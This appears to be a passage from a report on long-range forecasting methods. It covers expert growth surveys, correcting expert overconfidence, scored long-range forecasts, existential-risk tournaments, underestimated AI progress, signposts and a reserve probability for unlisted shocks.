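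The first 11 responses in Christensen's (2015) *Expert Survey on Long-Run Economic Growth* varied widely. The economists' central estimates ran from 0.6% to 4.3% a year, and their standard deviations from 0.17 to 2.16 points. Averaging their percentiles gave a combined standard deviation of 1.15 points, but this leaves out the disagreement between them, as averaging the ends of slow-growth and fast-growth intervals does. Giving each economist an equal chance of being right raises the combined standard deviation to 1.57 points.

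Resources for the Future, a research organisation in Washington, ran a second survey for the projections to 2300. Ten economists gave percentiles for average income in the OECD countries in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. They also gave ranges for 11 quantities whose true values the researchers already knew. The researchers gave more weight to economists whose ranges fitted these values better. Six of the nine who answered these questions passed the usual test of statistical accuracy. According to the appendix by Rennert and colleagues, 75% of 530 experts in 49 earlier studies had failed it.

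Passing is reassuring but is weak evidence about forecasts for 2300. With only eleven questions, an economist whose "90%" ranges contain the truth 70% of the time would still have about a 31% chance of missing no more than two. The questions also concern quantities already measured, and skill at those may not carry over to the next three centuries.

Rennert and colleagues then combined the economists' answers with Müller and colleagues' growth model. They kept the model's 2,000 simulated futures but changed their probabilities until the distribution of OECD income matched a target. The target followed the model alone in 2030, then gave the economists' answers steadily more weight, reaching about 41% in 2100 and 100% from 2200.

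The economists' range was narrower than the model's in all four years, and their median was lower. Their 1st and 99th percentiles for average growth to 2300 were −0.6% and 4.4% a year. Even the top of this narrower range is hard to picture, since 280 years of 4.4% growth would multiply income by about 170,000.

Rennert and colleagues also trimmed the model's most extreme paths, partly because no country in their historical data had shrunk by more than 1% a year, or grown by more than 3%, for a whole century. Trimming the fastest-growth paths is easy to defend, since they came from the model's mathematical form and would make the average person a multibillionaire. Trimming the low end is harder to defend, because the point of asking experts was to cover outcomes without historical precedent.

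One economist did cover it, by including events that would end civilisation. Rennert and colleagues left out that economist's figures because they considered such events outside the survey's scope and incompatible with the assumptions of US policy analysis. They also wrote that the figures distorted the combined result. A single answer can easily do this. If one economist in ten gives such events a 10% chance and all ten count equally, the combined chance is 1%, which is enough to determine the 1st percentile. The published range therefore applies only if civilisation survives.

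### Allowing for overconfidence

Experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow, especially when recent trends have been stable. *Stochastic population forecasts based on conditional expert opinions* (Billari, Graziani and Melilli, 2012) deals with this by assigning a lower probability to an expert's range. For Italy, it uses the official low and high scenarios and assumes, based on the size of past errors, that the true value has about a 50% chance of falling between them. Treating the same two figures as a 50% interval instead of an 80% one almost doubles the standard deviation.

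They also found a way to learn how long an expert expects a departure to last. It avoids asking for a correlation, which few people can judge. Suppose an expert on the imaginary country expects income to be 50 points above today's in year 25 and gives 60 as a high value. If 60 is the upper end of a 50% interval, the standard deviation in year 25 is 15 points. The forecaster then asks what income the expert would expect in year 50 if it had reached 60 in year 25.

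An answer of 100 means that the expert expects the extra 10 points to disappear, 110 that they will stay, and 120 that growth will remain faster. If the second 25 years add as much new uncertainty as the first, the standard deviation in year 50 is 15, 21 or 33 points respectively. The three answers correspond to a fixed line, a random walk and something close to a wandering drift, but the expert doesn't need to know these terms to choose between them.

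### How good are people's long-range probabilities?

Very few people have made probability forecasts decades ahead that have since been scored. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examines forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups judged which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and the 1997 group also judged which borders would change. Tetlock and colleagues chose these topics because they change slowly enough to give forecasters a fair chance.

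The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Zero is perfect, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and the others 0.057. The specialists also beat a rule that used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that chance could easily explain. As the horizon lengthened, errors grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

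The result for nuclear weapons is encouraging but rests on only three events, the tests by India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues compared the groups over 126 combinations of country and period, but most of these reflect the same few cases. When they rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired the bomb, the specialists' lead grew, and when they assumed a nuclear war had happened, it disappeared. They also list small samples and rushed answers among the study's weaknesses.

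The study's answer scale matters most for shocks. People could answer only in steps of 10%, and 65% of all answers were zero. The study therefore cannot show whether anyone can tell a 1% risk from a 5% one, which a forecaster must do to set a jump term. People are also bad at combining risks over time. A 1% chance each year comes to 63% over a century, but many people add the yearly chances and get 100%, or average them and answer 1%.

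Specialists have no reliable advantage in economics either. According to the World Economic Forum's *How often do economic forecasters get it right?* (2020), Japanese economists who specialised in macroeconomics or growth made errors in long-term growth forecasts about 0.2 percentage points larger than those of other economists, possibly because they had seen more of the high growth rates and official outlooks of the time.

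In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on existential risk with much longer-range questions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report answers from specialists and from "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-range questions. The median specialist gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe before 2100 would kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years, while the median superforecaster gave 9%. For human extinction the figures were 6% and 1%. Four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, hardly changed either group's forecasts.

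If the yearly risk is constant, a 20% risk by 2100 is about 13% over 50 years, and a 9% risk is about 6%. A forecaster could use 13% and 6% as the high and low values for a jump term. But until 2100 the tournament can show only how far informed people disagree and whether arguments persuade them, not who is right. A good record on questions that resolve within a year is weak evidence that someone can judge a risk that may never have come up before.

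### How people revise

The evidence about revising is better because short-range forecasts produce feedback quickly. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, analysed more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions from a four-year tournament. The most accurate forecasters revised often and in small steps, while the least accurate tended to repeat their first answer or make rare, large changes.

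Part of this is probably skill rather than method, because a person whose first forecast was good has less to correct. The advice also suits questions on which news arrives steadily, whereas a long-range forecaster may see one relevant figure a year and then a sudden shock such as a pandemic.

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found that people reacted too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence in laboratory experiments, sports betting and financial markets. They suggest this happens because people can tell which way evidence points but not how strongly, and so treat all evidence as more alike in strength than it is.

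Long-range forecasters see plenty of both weak and strong evidence. Suppose they want to know whether growth in the imaginary country has slowed from 2% to 1%. One year of 1% growth gives odds of only 1.13 to 1 in favour of the slowdown, while thirty years averaging 1% give odds of more than 40 to 1. People who overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence would cut the forecast too much after the first year and too little after thirty. Calculating the odds avoids both errors, provided the forecaster has described the alternatives well.

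### An upward surprise: progress in AI

Most of the shocks so far have pushed a series down, but artificial intelligence is a recent case of the opposite. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

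Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI models would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The models had solved 94% by September.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated from OpenAI's figures that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The usual scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown. In this report's terms, the acceleration is a trend break. A sevenfold change can be distinguished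 from noise much sooner than a half-point change in economic growth, but less than a year of data from one company cannot show how long it will last.

Forecasters had not revised their short-range forecasts enough. Most groups erred in the same direction, as happens when forecasters revise too slowly. These errors are not independent, however, because revenue and test scores both depend on how capable the models are, so they may all come from one large surprise. The company leaders' errors also show that the most extreme forecast was not necessarily the best.

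The longer range is harder to judge. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens before 2100. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The panel answered in April and May, before the September result in mathematics and METR's analysis, so its next answers will show how far such evidence moves its forecasts.

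The medians are probably too late, although nothing has yet proved them wrong. The same kinds of forecaster had just underestimated progress over 18 months, and the newest evidence points to faster progress. Those errors don't show how much too late the medians are, because solving mathematics problems is a different achievement from doing every such job better than most professionals. A forecaster starting from the panel's answers would do best to move a good deal of probability to earlier dates while keeping some on late ones, instead of replacing 2050 with another single year.

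### Scenarios and signposts

Scenarios help people think about futures that a model would not produce, but without probabilities they are not a forecast. The US government's estimates of the damage from carbon emissions used five scenarios of growth and population and weighted them equally, although the scenarios' designers had not assigned them probabilities. *Long-term population projections*, a 2024 study of lasting low fertility, is more careful and describes its results as what would happen if fertility took certain paths.

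Once scenarios have probabilities, a forecaster can decide in advance what evidence would change those probabilities. Suppose there is an 80% chance that growth in the imaginary country stays at 2% a year and a 20% chance that it has dropped to 1%. The forecaster chooses average growth below 1.5% over the next ten years as a signpost. With yearly noise of 2 points, this happens 21% of the time if growth is still 2% and 79% of the time if it is 1%.

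| | Chance of slow growth | Expected growth over the following 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 20% | 90 points |
| Ten-year growth below 1.5% | 48% | 76 points |
| Ten-year growth above 1.5% | 6% | 97 points |

The two revisions, weighted by how likely each result is, average to the original 90, as planned revisions should. Writing the numbers down before the result is known makes it harder to explain away strong evidence or overreact to a single bad year.

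A signpost has to be precise enough to check. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that many old long-range forecasts are worded too vaguely to score, and it warns that nobody may still be measuring the relevant quantity when a forecast comes due. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that rival schools of thought agree in advance on how much each will revise its view after a given result, and that someone keep a public record of whether they did.

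Recording the reasons for a judgement also helps forecasters revise it. Readers of population projections often can't tell where the assumptions came from, so a 2023 survey described by Goujon and Icardi asked demographers to assess 240 arguments about fertility, mortality and migration. If an argument behind a forecast for 2070 fails, a forecaster who recorded it knows which assumption to change.

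### A reserve for events nobody listed

Signposts only work for possibilities that someone has thought of. To allow for the others, a forecaster can set aside a small probability and spread it over a much wider range of outcomes. In the example, the random walk with an estimated drift has a standard deviation of 17 points in year 50. The table shows the effect of moving part of the probability to a distribution with the same centre and four times the standard deviation.

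| Probability in reserve | Half-width of 90% interval | Half-width of 99% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 45 |
| 1% | 29 | 48 |
| 5% | 31 | 89 |
| 10% | 35 | 114 |

The reserve can be criticised as arbitrary. No record can show whether it should be 1% or 10%, and a forecaster could use it to excuse any miss. The factor of four is also a guess, as is the assumption that unlisted events are as likely to be good as bad.

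Leaving out the reserve is also a choice, since it sets the probability of an unlisted shock at zero. Past forecasts have failed for reasons nobody had listed, such as HIV/AIDS in the population forecasts of the 1970s. In the table, going from no reserve to 5% widens the 90% interval by only 3 points, so the reserve's size matters little to a planner who uses that interval. But the 99% interval doubles, so its width is mostly the forecaster's guess. A forecaster who cannot defend 5% against 1% should publish the 90% interval with the reserve stated beside it, and omit the 99% interval.
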